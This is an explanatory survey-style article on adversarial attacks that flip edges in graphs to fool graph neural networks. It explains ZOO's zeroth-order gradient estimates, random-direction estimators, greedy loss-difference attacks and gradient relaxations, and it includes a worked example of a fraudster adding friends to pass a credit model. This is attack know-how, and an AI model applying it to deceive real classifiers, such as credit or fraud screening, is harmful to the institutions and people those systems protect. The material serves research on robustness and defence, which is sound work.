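# Estimating the effect of flipping a graph edge from loss differences: zeroth-order attacks on discrete inputs

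## What does the attacker change, and what can the attacker see?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to the data that leads the model to a wrong output. When the data form a graph, a set of items with links between them, the attacker often adds or deletes a link. One way to choose the link is to try changing different links, measure how much each change moves the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and keep the change that moves it most. This uses only differences between loss values and requires no access to the inside of the model. The approach comes from attacks on image classifiers, especially ZOO, a 2017 method that estimates slopes from pairs of loss values. Links can't be changed by very small amounts as pixels can, because a link is either present or absent.

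### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a social network, the nodes are accounts and the edges are friendships. The adjacency matrix A of a graph with N nodes is an N × N table whose entry A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j, and 0 otherwise. Friendships are mutual, so A_ij = A_ji. Each node also has a list of numbers called its features, such as the age of the account or the sum of its payments.

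A graph neural network (GNN) computes an output for every node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. It does so in layers. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard design, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, give the rule for one layer as

h_i^(k) = σ( Σ_j Ã_ij W^(k−1) h_j^(k−1) )

Here h_i^(k) is the list of numbers representing node i after layer k, the sum runs over node i and its neighbours, W holds the weights learned in training, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Ã is the adjacency matrix with a link from each node to itself, rescaled by each node's number of neighbours. Because of the rescaling, adding an edge also makes the existing edges at both its ends contribute less to the sum. After K layers, a node's output depends on nodes up to K steps away. The last layer gives one score per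 class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a credit model, which may learn that users connected to many high-credit users tend to have high credit too. A fraudster can then befriend such people on Facebook or LinkedIn with almost no effort. As a much simplified version, suppose the model averages the creditworthiness ratings of a person and all their friends, and approves anyone who scores 0.5 or above. A fraudster rated 0.1, with two friends rated 0.3 and 0.2, scores 0.2. Adding one friend rated 0.9 raises the score to 0.375, and adding three raises it to 0.55, although the fraudster's own record has not changed. In a real network, with learned weights and several layers, the best link to add is rarely so obvious.

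Edges are also the part of a social network that an outsider can most easily influence. Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker can affect the interactions between accounts but can hardly close other people's accounts or edit their profiles. Their own work concerns models that classify whole graphs, such as a graph built from a program to decide whether it is malware.

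Changing one well-chosen edge can shift a prediction far from that edge, because information passes along edges, as the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) observes. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) measured how often attacks succeed with a budget of one change per target node. On Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations, six optimised attacks made an already trained GCN misclassify between 26 and 32 per cent of the target nodes it had previously classified correctly. A rule that takes little computation, and picks edges by the nodes' features and number of neighbours, achieved 13 per cent. Against GNNGuard, a model with a built-in defence, the optimised attacks achieved only 7 to 8 per cent. None of these methods queried the model under attack, so the figures don't show how well loss differences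 work, but they give an idea of how much a careful choice of edge can matter.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

An edge flip adds an absent edge or deletes a present one. It turns A_ij into 1 − A_ij and does the same to the mirror entry. The attacker's loss, written L, is the number the attacker wants to raise. A common choice starts from the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class. The margin is positive while the model is right and negative once it is wrong. Taking its negative as the attacker's loss means that the attack on a node succeeds when L rises above zero. Xu and colleagues cap this quantity once the model is wrong by a chosen amount, so an attack on many nodes gains nothing by spending further flips on nodes it has already won. (They state the problem with the opposite sign, as a loss to minimise.)

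Number the pairs of nodes that the attacker could flip from 1 to M, and let s_m be 1 if the attacker flips pair m and 0 if not. The attack problem is then:

maximise L(A with the chosen flips), subject to s_1 + s_2 + … + s_M ≤ B, each s_m being 0 or 1

B is the budget, the largest number of edges the attacker may flip. If the attacker can change any edge in the graph, the number of candidate edges M is N(N−1)/2. *Bandits for Structure Perturbation-based Black-box Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2022) lets the attacker flip only edges at the target node, which leaves N − 1 candidates, and adds a second limit for the case where some edges are harder to change than others. Dai and colleagues allow new edges only between nodes that are already close together, since a new friendship between people with no friends in common looks suspicious.

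The obvious method is to try every permitted set of flips and keep the best, and it fails even on very small graphs. Take 20 nodes and a budget of 5. There are 190 pairs. The number of ways to choose exactly 5 of them is

190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186 / 120 = 1,956,800,538

and with the smaller sets included the total passes two billion. On 100 nodes there are 4,950 pairs and about 2.5 × 10^16 sets of five. For a sense of the expense, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, quote a price of $2.40 per thousand predictions from one commercial image classifier. At that rate the search on the 20-node graph would cost some $4.8 million. Confining the flips to the target node helps at this size (19 candidates and 11,628 sets of five), but not for long, because a graph of 5,000 nodes again has more than 10^16 sets.

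A shortcut to the exact answer is also unlikely. Wang and colleagues class the problem as NP-hard, a kind of knapsack problem, so no known method reliably finds the best set of flips in reasonable time as graphs grow. Attackers therefore settle for approximations. The simplest is the greedy attack, which scores every single flip, makes the best one, and scores the rest again. Choosing five flips this way on the 20-node graph takes 190 + 189 + 188 + 187 + 186 = 940 trials instead of two billion. However, a greedy attack can miss two flips that do little separately but a lot together.

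### Before or after training

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph on which a trained model makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph on which the model will train. *Adversarial Attacks on Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) covers both with one formula, in which the attacker's loss depends on weights obtained by training on some graph. The attack is evasion if that graph is the clean one and poisoning if it is the altered one.

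Testing a flip exactly takes much more computation for poisoning than for evasion. An evasion attacker runs a trained model once per candidate flip, while an exact comparison for poisoning would require training a new model for every candidate, 940 of them in the small example. Zhang and colleagues instead score all candidates with the current weights and retrain only once after each flip they make. The scores are approximate because they leave out how training would respond to the change.

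### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute anything that its owner can. A gray-box attacker knows the data (the graph, the features and the training labels) but not the model. The attacker usually trains a surrogate model on the same data, finds edge flips that harm the surrogate, and relies on them to harm the real model too. Zhang and colleagues use a simplified two-layer GCN as the surrogate. A black-box attacker can only query the model, which means sending it an input and reading the output. The model's owner may charge for queries or limit their number. Even a black-box attacker has to know part of the graph to alter it. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which nodes are and are not the target's neighbours, which is reasonable if the target is the attacker's own account.

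Published work does not always follow these definitions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) counts as gray-box any knowledge between white-box and black-box, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its weights. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a "strict black-box" attack that works entirely through a surrogate and uses no outputs of the victim model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), however, lets the black-box attacker see the full adjacency matrix and the features, and make queries that return scores or labels. Two attacks called "black-box" may therefore assume very different access, so a reader comparing their success rates should first check whether either of them made queries.

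### What a query returns

The form of the model's output matters most for computing a loss difference. Ilyas and colleagues distinguish outputs that give probabilities for every class, scores for only the top few classes (or just the top one), or labels without scores. Their examples are commercial image services. In 2018, Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for a varying number of top classes, and Google Photos attached labels without scores. An output that names only the predicted class is called a hard label.

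To illustrate what each output lets the attacker do, suppose a target node belongs to the first of three classes and the attacker tries two edge flips, P and Q, one at a time.

| | Before | After flip P | After flip Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three classes | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 |
| Loss difference, all scores visible (negative margin) | | +0.13 | −0.02 |
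| Loss difference, only the top score visible (its negative) | | +0.07 | +0.08 |
| Loss difference, only the label visible | | 0 | 0 |

With all the scores, the attacker can compute the margin and see that P nearly closes the gap while Q widens it slightly. With only the top score, the attacker can still compute a loss from the correct class's score, which falls in both cases. But this loss ranks Q above P and leads to the wrong edge, because the attacker can't see the runner-up's score. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two classes and the scores are probabilities, since one score then determines the other. If the model returns only a label, the loss has just two values, one for right and one for wrong, so every loss difference is zero until a flip changes the prediction. Attacks on such models need a substitute for the loss.

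Attacks need many more queries when the attacker sees less of the model's output. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on an image classifier, with attacks that had to force one particular wrong class. The median attack took 11,550 queries when the attacker saw all the probabilities, 49,624 when it saw only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million when it saw only the top label. Each setting had its own algorithm, so the ratios don't isolate the effect of hiding the probabilities, but the gap between 11,550 and 2.7 million is too wide for the difference in algorithms to be the main explanation.

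### Gradients, and doing without them

A white-box attacker can use the gradient of the loss, which is faster than trial and error. The gradient consists of one slope for each entry of the input, the rate at which the loss begins to change as that entry moves. A single backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. An edge entry can only be 0 or 1, but the formulas of a GNN also work for values in between, and letting the entries take such values is called a relaxation. Dai and colleagues attach a coefficient to every pair of nodes, joined or not, and compute the slope of the loss with respect to each. Their white-box attack greedily picks the pairs with the steepest slopes, adding a missing edge where the slope is positive and deleting an existing one where it is negative.

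A zeroth-order method uses only values of the function, never derivatives supplied by the model. It replaces the derivative with a finite difference, which is the difference in loss between two nearby points divided by the distance between them. When the attacker has to submit an actual graph to the model, the only other point available for an edge is the flipped entry, at distance 1. The finite difference is then the loss after the flip minus the loss before it, with the sign reversed for a deletion because a deletion lowers the entry. This is slower than computing a gradient. On the 20-node graph, it takes 191 evaluations of the loss (one for the unchanged graph and one for each of the 190 pairs of nodes) instead of one backward pass.

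The first of two reasons to accept that trade-off is that the gradient may be unavailable. Wang and colleagues note that companies often offer a valuable model only through an interface that returns predictions, so an attacker cannot compute the gradient directly. Loss differences are then a makeshift substitute, and each one requires a query.

The second reason applies even to an attacker who has the gradient. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at an edge's current value, but a flip changes that value all the way from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the slope may change in between. Zhang and colleagues state as a proposition that choosing edges by gradient is not guaranteed to improve the objective. Although they could differentiate their surrogate model, they scored flips by loss differences, which they describe as zeroth-order estimates of the gradient. A flip with a positive loss difference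 does raise the surrogate's loss at its current weights, because the attacker has already computed the loss after the flip. Whether it also raises the real model's loss depends on how closely the surrogate resembles that model. Since the surrogate runs on the attacker's own machine, these comparisons take computing time but no queries to the real model.

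## How does ZOO get a gradient from loss values alone?

In 2017, attackers who couldn't see an image classifier's weights usually relied on a surrogate model, but images that fooled the surrogate often failed to fool the real classifier. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), short for zeroth-order optimisation, needs no surrogate. It takes one of the strongest white-box attacks of the time and estimates the gradient the attack needs from loss differences on the real classifier.

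### A loss built from the model's outputs

The white-box attack that ZOO adapts, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for an altered image x that stays close to the original x_0 but that the classifier gets wrong. It minimises

‖x − x_0‖² + c · f(x)

The first term is the distortion, the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The function f measures how far the attack still is from success, and the constant c sets how much success counts against distortion. Carlini and Wagner compute f from the logits, the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities in its last step. An outside attacker sees only the probabilities, written F, so ZOO uses

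f(x) = max{ log F_correct(x) − log F_runner-up(x), −κ }

This is the margin, computed from log-probabilities. ZOO lowers f, which is the same as raising the attacker's loss −f. With κ = 0, the setting in ZOO's experiments, f stops falling once the classifier is wrong, and the rest of the attack reduces the distortion. In a targeted attack, which must produce one chosen wrong class, f is the log-probability of the most probable other class minus that of the chosen class.

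The logarithm matters because a well-trained classifier often gives nearly all the probability to one class. In ZOO's hardest experiment, the classifier gave an image a 97.0 per cent probability of being a bagel and a 0.0006 per cent probability of being a grand piano, the attack's target class. If a small change to the image doubles the piano's probability to 0.0012 per cent, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks by only 0.000006, but the gap between their logarithms falls by 0.69, from about 12.

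The logarithm also undoes the network's last step. A network computes the probability of class i as exp(Z_i), where Z_i is the logit, divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. That sum is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

log F_i − log F_j = Z_i − Z_j

ZOO's f therefore equals the white-box f exactly, as long as the model returns the probabilities with enough digits.

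### Two nearby values give a slope

For pixel value i, ZOO estimates the slope of f with a symmetric difference:

slope_i ≈ [f(x + h e_i) − f(x − h e_i)] / 2h

Adding h e_i to the image raises pixel value i by h and leaves the others alone. Chen and colleagues set h = 0.0001 throughout. To see why they step in both directions, expand f along that one pixel:

f(x ± h) = f(x) ± h f′(x) + (h²/2) f″(x) ± (h³/6) f‴(x) + …

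Subtracting one expansion from the other removes f(x) and the f″ term. Dividing by 2h then leaves f′(x) plus an error of about (h²/6) f‴(x), so a step a thousand times smaller makes the error about a million times smaller. A one-sided difference, [f(x + h) − f(x)]/h, keeps the f″ term and has an error of about (h/2) f″(x). For x³ at x = 1, where the true slope is 3, a step of 0.1 gives 3.01 with the symmetric difference and 3.31 with the one-sided difference.

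Rounding limits how small h can be. If the slope is 0.01, the two values of f differ by only 0.000002, and a little rounding in the model's output can hide that difference. Chen and colleagues accept some inaccuracy because another well-known attack, the fast gradient sign method, works using only the sign of each slope. The attacker also needs a model that accepts finer pixel values than ordinary image files can store. These files store brightness in 256 levels, which are about 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so they can't record a change of h = 0.0001 in one pixel.

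With the value of f at the unchanged image, the attacker can estimate the second derivative too, which tells how quickly the slope itself changes:

curvature_i ≈ [f(x + h e_i) − 2f(x) + f(x − h e_i)] / h²

For x³ at x = 1 and a step of 0.1, the second-derivative estimate is (1.331 − 2 + 0.729)/0.01 = 6, the correct value. It requires only one extra query for the whole image, because f(x) is the same for every pixel.

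### Avoiding the full gradient

Inception-v3, the largest classifier that ZOO attacked, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 pixel values. ZOO needs two queries per value, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. At the $2.40 per thousand predictions that Ilyas and colleagues quoted, each gradient would cost nearly $1,300, and an attack may need hundreds of them.

ZOO uses coordinate descent instead of computing a full gradient. It picks a few pixel values at random, estimates the slope of the loss along each, changes those values together and picks again. Chen and colleagues handled 128 values per iteration to use the graphics processor efficiently. This takes 256 queries per iteration, or 257 with the second derivatives.

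ZOO can use either of two rules to decide how far to move each value. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, which gives the step to the lowest point of the parabola through the three measured losses. Where the curvature is zero or negative, the parabola has no lowest point, so the rule instead takes a step proportional to the slope. ADAM, a method common in training neural networks, keeps running averages of each value's slope and squared slope, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. The step size then depends little on the scale of the slopes. ADAM was faster and caused less distortion than Newton's method in all four comparisons on small images.

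For large images, even this is slow, so ZOO also searches a smaller space. The attacker chooses a coarse noise pattern of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, rather than a change for each of the image's 268,203 values, and stretches it by interpolation to cover the full image. The image itself keeps its original resolution. A coarse pattern may be unable to fool the classifier, so for difficult images the attack enlarges the pattern in stages, to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128. As the pattern grows, ZOO uses importance sampling to choose which values to query. It divides the image into 8 × 8 regions and more often picks values from regions where the noise has already changed a lot, usually near the main object.

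### The experiments of 2017

Chen and colleagues first tested ZOO on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). On each dataset they ran 200 untargeted attacks and 900 targeted ones, using 100 images and attacking each image once for each of the nine wrong classes. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR10, untargeted | CIFAR10, targeted |
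|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (Carlini and Wagner) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ZOO with ADAM | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Surrogate, fast gradient sign method | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Surrogate, Carlini and Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

ZOO's distortion was within about 1 per cent of the white-box attack's on MNIST and 5 to 11 per cent larger on CIFAR10. ZOO took about three times as long as the white-box attack on MNIST and 17 to 25 times as long on CIFAR10.

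The surrogates did badly even though they had the same architecture as the models under attack, which a real attacker could not count on. But the comparison favors ZOO because Chen and colleagues reported minutes, not queries. They allowed ZOO up to 3,000 iterations, or 768,000 queries, on each MNIST image, and repeated the search up to nine times to find a good value of c. The surrogate attacks started from 150 images and didn't need a long series of queries for each new target. The results show that loss differences can replace the gradient when queries are unlimited, but they provide little evidence about attackers who can make only a limited number.

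On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 150 images that Inception-v3 classified correctly. Each attack used the coarse 32 × 32 pattern and stopped after 1,500 iterations, which took about 20 minutes and 384,000 queries. ZOO succeeded on 88.9 per cent of the images, compared with 100 per cent for the white-box attack. ZOO's average distortion was about three times as large (1.20 against 0.37). They did not run a surrogate attack here because they considered it impractical to train a large enough surrogate.

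The bagel image was a deliberately hard case, because the untargeted attack had already failed on it and grand piano was a very unlikely target class. The attack ran for 20,000 iterations, or about 260 minutes, and enlarged its pattern at iterations 2,000 and 10,000. It first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, when the bagel's probability had fallen to about 0.6 per cent and the piano's had risen just above it. The attack took until iteration 17,403 without importance sampling and never succeeded without the gradual enlargement. These results come from one image, so they show that the techniques can matter but not how much they usually help.

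### Changing every pixel at once

An attacker can also change all the pixel values together, in a random direction, and measure how the loss responds. The idea is older than ZOO. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), which uses such methods to adapt black-box models to new data, traces one version to a 1992 paper by James Spall that needs only two queries per step. For an input with d values and q random directions u_1, …, u_q, each of length 1, the estimate is

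ĝ = (d/q) · Σ_k { [f(x + μu_k) − f(x)] / μ } · u_k

μ is the step size. Each term is one direction multiplied by the measured slope along it. Many versions leave out the factor d and use a larger step when updating the input. The estimate takes q + 1 queries, or 2q with symmetric differences. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), an attack on software that reads text from document images, uses the symmetric form because 2q does not depend on image size, whereas changing one pixel value at a time takes 2d queries.

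The error depends on the size of the image. In the simplest case, a linear function with true gradient g, the measured slope along u is exactly g·u. The estimate from a single direction is then d(g·u)u.

1. The squares of u's d entries add up to 1, so each has an average of 1/d. The product of two different entries averages zero, because a random direction favours no combination of signs. It follows that (g·u)u averages g/d, and the estimate averages g, which is correct.
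2. Since u has length 1, the squared length of the estimate is d²(g·u)². The average of (g·u)² is ‖g‖²/d, so the average squared length is d‖g‖².
3. The mean squared error is the average squared length minus the squared length of the average, d‖g‖² − ‖g‖² = (d − 1)‖g‖².
4. Averaging q independent directions divides this by q:

mean squared error = (d − 1)/q · ‖g‖²

The 20-node graph has d = 190 node pairs, whose entries we treat as continuous for now. With 10 directions, the mean squared error is 18.9 times the squared length of the gradient, so the typical error is more than four times as long as the gradient. With 190 directions, which take 191 queries, the mean squared error is still 0.995 times the squared length, hardly better than guessing that the gradient is zero. Changing the 190 entries one at a time takes the same number of queries and gives the exact gradient for a linear function.

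The derivation uses only the length of u and the averages in step 1, and these are the same if u is a single entry picked at random. Sampling random entries therefore gives the same mean squared error as sampling random directions, as long as the attacker may pick an entry twice. If the attacker never repeats an entry, the error falls to (d − q)/q · ‖g‖², which is zero when q = d.

Choosing better directions can't reduce the variance much. *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) proves that, for very small steps, directions of fixed length already give the lowest variance possible for this type of estimator. Directions drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose lengths vary, do slightly worse, with d + 1 in place of d − 1. The paper also finds another family of directions that achieves the lowest variance and gives more accurate estimates where the gradient is large, but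 constructing these directions exactly requires the gradient the attacker is trying to find.

An estimate this noisy is still useful because it tends to point the right way. For a linear function, the product of g and the estimate is an average of terms d(g·u)², which are never negative, so a step against the estimate never raises f. On a curved function the step must also be short. A standard inequality, which *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) uses to analyse a defence, shows how short. If β limits how fast the gradient can change, a step of size η against ĝ changes f by at most

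−η g·ĝ + (β/2) η² ‖ĝ‖²

Putting in the averages from the derivation and choosing the best η gives a guaranteed average fall of

‖g‖²/(2β) · q/(q + d − 1)

A step with the exact gradient would guarantee an improvement of ‖g‖²/(2β). A step in one random direction guarantees 1/d of that, so the attacker needs about d steps of two queries each to match one full-gradient step, which takes d + 1 or 2d queries. By this worst-case measure, random directions save few or no queries in total. But they allow progress from the first few queries, and an attack may succeed long before it has used as many queries as one full gradient requires. Random directions have become a standard tool. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), another paper on defence, presents the Gaussian version and random search as two common approaches to attacking models that return scores.

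### Reducing the noise without more queries

Recent work tries to get a better estimate from the same number of queries. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, found a way to do so by comparing the random-direction estimator with reinforcement learning. In policy optimisation, a program draws an action at random, receives a reward, and shifts its distribution of actions towards those that earned more. Suppose the program takes only one action, the action is a point x = θ + μu drawn from a Gaussian distribution around the current input θ, and the reward is −f(x). REINFORCE, a classic rule for this problem, estimates the gradient of the average loss as

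[(x − θ)/μ²] · [f(x) − b]

The number b is a baseline, which may be anything that doesn't depend on the draw. Since x − θ = μu, choosing b = f(θ) turns the rule into

{ [f(θ + μu) − f(θ)] / μ } · u

This is the Gaussian random-direction estimator. Here, subtracting f(θ) reduces noise. It isn't needed to get the right answer on average, because u averages zero, so any constant b drops out. If f is near 5 everywhere and varies by 0.01, leaving out the subtraction would multiply every random direction by about 5 instead of about 0.01.

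Other baselines may reduce the noise further. ZoAR, the method that Qiu, Xie and colleagues built on this, uses the average of recent loss values as b and computes each new estimate from the latest queries and those of the previous several iterations. Reusing old queries requires no new loss evaluations and makes the estimate less noisy. But those queries were made around earlier inputs, so the estimate is partly out of date, especially when the history is long or the input changes quickly.

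In tests on a small MNIST classifier, ZoAR used two new queries per iteration and a history of six iterations, with results averaged over five runs. With one common update rule, the plain random-direction method needed about 6,530 iterations to succeed and ZoAR needed about 1,100, a reported speed-up of 5.92 times. The averaged baseline alone accounted for a factor of two. With a different update rule that already damps noise, the two methods needed 2,330 and 856 iterations, a speed-up of 2.72 times. How much ZoAR helps thus depends on how noisy the attack was to begin with. The paper calls the plain random-direction method "Vanilla ZOO", but it is different from Chen and colleagues' 2017 ZOO attack, so the 5.92 figure doesn't measure ZoAR's speed-up over that attack.

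ZOO estimates the curvature for each pixel value separately, which ignores how changing one pixel affects the slope for another. The full table of these effects, the Hessian, has d² entries, and filling it by finite differences takes on the order of d² queries. In *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026) estimate it from the same random-direction queries that give the gradient. Their attack on an MNIST classifier took a third as many iterations as the plain method, even without reusing old queries.

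### From pixels to edges

Chen and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that others adapt ZOO to speech, time series and graphs, which they called a natural extension. Much of the method carries over to graphs. An attacker can use the same logarithmic loss on a graph neural network that returns class probabilities, and can try randomly selected node pairs just as ZOO tries randomly selected pixel values.

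ZOO's finite difference can't be applied directly to graph edges. For an absent edge, the attacker would need the loss with A_ij at 0.0001 and at −0.0001. For a present edge, the two values would be 1.0001 and 0.9999. An edge is either present or absent, so a service that accepts a list of friendships has no way to enter these values. A random direction has the same problem, since it would change every entry of the matrix by a different fraction. Some zeroth-order attacks do use larger steps. ZoAR's MNIST attack used μ = 0.5, and according to its paper, tiny steps hardly change the value of a function that moves in jumps. But an attacker who flips an edge can't choose the step size.

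## What does a loss difference measure when an edge is either present or absent?

The loss difference measures exactly how much flipping an edge changes the loss. An attacker on a graph needs this change rather than the slope, which a finite difference can't estimate reliably over a step as large as an edge flip.

### The loss difference and the greedy attack

Write A^(uv) for the adjacency matrix after the attacker flips the edge between nodes u and v and leaves every other edge alone. The loss difference for this flip is

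D(u,v) = L(A^(uv)) − L(A)

A positive value means that the flip helps the attacker. The definition is the same for additions and deletions, so the attacker can compare the two directly. Zhang and colleagues build their greedy attack on it:

1. Compute L on the current graph.
2. For each candidate pair of nodes, flip the edge, compute L again, subtract the value from step 1, and undo the flip.
3. Make the flip with the largest loss difference.
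4. Remove that pair from the candidates, so that a later round can't reverse the flip. In a poisoning attack, also retrain the surrogate on the altered graph.
5. Repeat until the attack has made B flips.

In an evasion attack, the attacker has to run step 1 only in the first round. In later rounds, they already know the loss on the current graph from testing the flip that produced it.

Each round raises the loss at fixed weights as long as a candidate flip has a positive loss difference. Once every difference is zero or negative, an attacker with budget left should either stop or look for flips that raise the loss only in combination.

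Loss differences can also replace gradients in formulas designed for continuous inputs. Zhang and colleagues want to make a model's predictions less fair without noticeably changing its accuracy. If the inputs were continuous, they could follow the gradient of the unfairness measure after removing the component that would change the model's ordinary loss. On a graph, they compute two loss differences for each candidate flip, one for unfairness and one for the ordinary loss, and substitute the two lists of differences for the gradients in the formula. Each flip's score is then the unfairness it adds minus a multiple of the change it causes in the ordinary loss.

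### Attacks that use the gradient

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, considered gradient methods unsuited to graphs because the entries are discrete. Their attack, Nettack, instead uses a linearised model in which the effect of each change is quick to compute. A year later, Xu and colleagues showed that a relaxation makes gradient methods usable after all. They let each flip variable s_m take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 raises the entry of an absent edge from 0 to 0.3, or lowers the entry of a present edge from 1 to 0.7. The slope of the loss with respect to s_m is then

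(1 − 2A_m) · ∂L/∂A_m

where A_m is the current entry for pair m, and its mirror entry moves with it. The factor in brackets is 1 for an absent edge and −1 for a present one, so it reverses the sign of the gradient for deletions. The result is the gradient's prediction of what the flip will gain. The simplest first-order attacks (those that use first derivatives), such as the one by Dai and colleagues, greedily make the flips with the largest predictions.

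Xu and colleagues change all the flip variables together. Each round takes a step along the gradient and then brings the variables back within their limits, which are 0 to 1 for each variable and the budget B for their total. If the total is too high, the attack subtracts the same amount from every variable and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1, choosing the amount so that the total is B. For example, with a budget of 2 and values of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.4, it subtracts 0.15 and ends with 1, 0.75 and 0.25. After the last round, the attack treats the values as probabilities and draws several random sets of flips. It then compares the losses on the actual graphs these flips produce and keeps the best set within the budget.

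This approach needs a slope for every pair of nodes, which takes a lot of memory. PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, has about 194 million pairs, and an attack that stores the full matrix needs around 20 GB, according to Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*. Their attack, PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent), works on a random block of pairs, much as ZOO works on a few pixel values at a time. After each update, it replaces the pairs that have gained no probability of being flipped with new random pairs, or the least promising half of the block if more than half have gained some. In a final phase, it stops replacing pairs and refines the probabilities. Its memory use grows with the block size rather than the number of pairs, so Geisler and colleagues could attack all the nodes of a 2.5-million-node graph at once.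 Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025), in *EvA*, still counted PR-BCD among the best gradient-based attacks.

### The slope at the start and the change over the whole flip

To compare the gradient's prediction with the loss difference, suppose a flip could happen gradually. Let φ(t) be the loss when the entry has moved a fraction t of the way from its old value to its new one. Then

D = φ(1) − φ(0) = ∫ φ′(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

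The loss difference is the average slope over the whole flip. The gradient's prediction is φ′(0), the slope at the start. The two are equal if the loss changes linearly, but otherwise they may differ.

How much they can differ depends on how fast the slope changes. Suppose it never changes faster than a rate β. Then φ′(t) differs from φ′(0) by at most βt, and the average of βt between 0 and 1 is β/2, so

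|D − φ′(0)| ≤ β/2

The β/2 bound on the gradient's error comes from the error of the one-sided difference, (h/2)f″, with h = 1. With ZOO's h of 0.0001, the bound would be ten thousand times smaller. For an edge flip, the bound guarantees that the gradient's prediction has the right sign only if the prediction's magnitude exceeds β/2. It guarantees the right order of two flips only if their predictions differ by more than β.

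Zhang and colleagues' proposition that gradient-based flips may not help rests on Taylor's theorem. The theorem gives the change in the loss as the slope times the step, plus a remainder that shrinks faster than the step. An attacker who can choose the step size can therefore make it small enough that the slope determines whether the loss rises or falls. A flip always has length 1, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the remainder is small at that distance.

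The bound also assumes a smooth loss, and many neural networks are not smooth. *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output rises by 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, but software usually treats the slope at 0 as 0, so the gradient there predicts no change.

A smooth function can mislead the gradient too. Zhang and colleagues sketch a case with two edges, both absent, where the gradient chooses the wrong one. This formula behaves in the same way:

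f(a,b) = a − a² + b²/2

At (0,0) the slopes are 1 for a and 0 for b, so a first-order attack adds edge a. But adding a leaves the loss at f(1,0) = 0, while adding b raises it to f(0,1) = 0.5. The slope along a is 1 − 2a, which falls from 1 to −1 during the flip, so the loss rises to 0.25 at the halfway point and then drops back to 0. Along b, the slope rises from 0 to 1. The gradient's errors are 1 for a and 0.5 for b, the largest that the bound allows with β = 2 and β = 1 respectively. The gradient would identify the better edge if the attacker could take a step shorter than 2/3, because moving a that far would raise the loss more than moving b.

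Taking many small steps and rounding at the end doesn't necessarily fix this. Suppose the attacker runs a relaxed attack on f with a budget of one flip, and both variables start at 0, as they do in PR-BCD. Variable a rises to 0.5 and stops because its slope there is zero. Variable b never moves because its slope is zero from the start. The attack then draws random sets of flips, each of which adds either a or nothing, and neither increases f. If b started slightly above 0, its slope would be positive, and it would grow until it had used the whole budget, so the attack would find the right edge.

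Squared terms like these occur in graph neural networks. In a two-layer network, information can travel from u to v in one layer and back to u in the next, so the output contains the product A_uv · A_vu, which is the square of a single edge's value. Leaving aside the rescaling by degree, adding the edge raises this product from 0 to 1, but its slope at 0 is 0. Deleting the edge lowers the product by 1, but its slope at 1 is 2. A gradient estimate of this route's effect is therefore zero for additions and twice the true size for deletions.

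Akhondzadeh and colleagues looked for such errors in a two-layer GCN on CoraML, another citation network. They sampled possible edges around each node and, for every node, found several whose flip moved the loss in the opposite direction from the gradient's prediction. They also found pairs of flips whose joint effect had the opposite sign from their separate effects. The errors therefore occur all over the graph, but we can't tell from these results what share of all flips they affect, and so how much they weaken an attack.

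### Using more than one slope

One remedy is to average the gradient over several points along the flip. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) do this in *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, computing the gradient at a series of intermediate edge values. The average approximates the integral above. With the weights and all other edges fixed, that integral equals the loss difference, so it can be computed exactly from two loss values.

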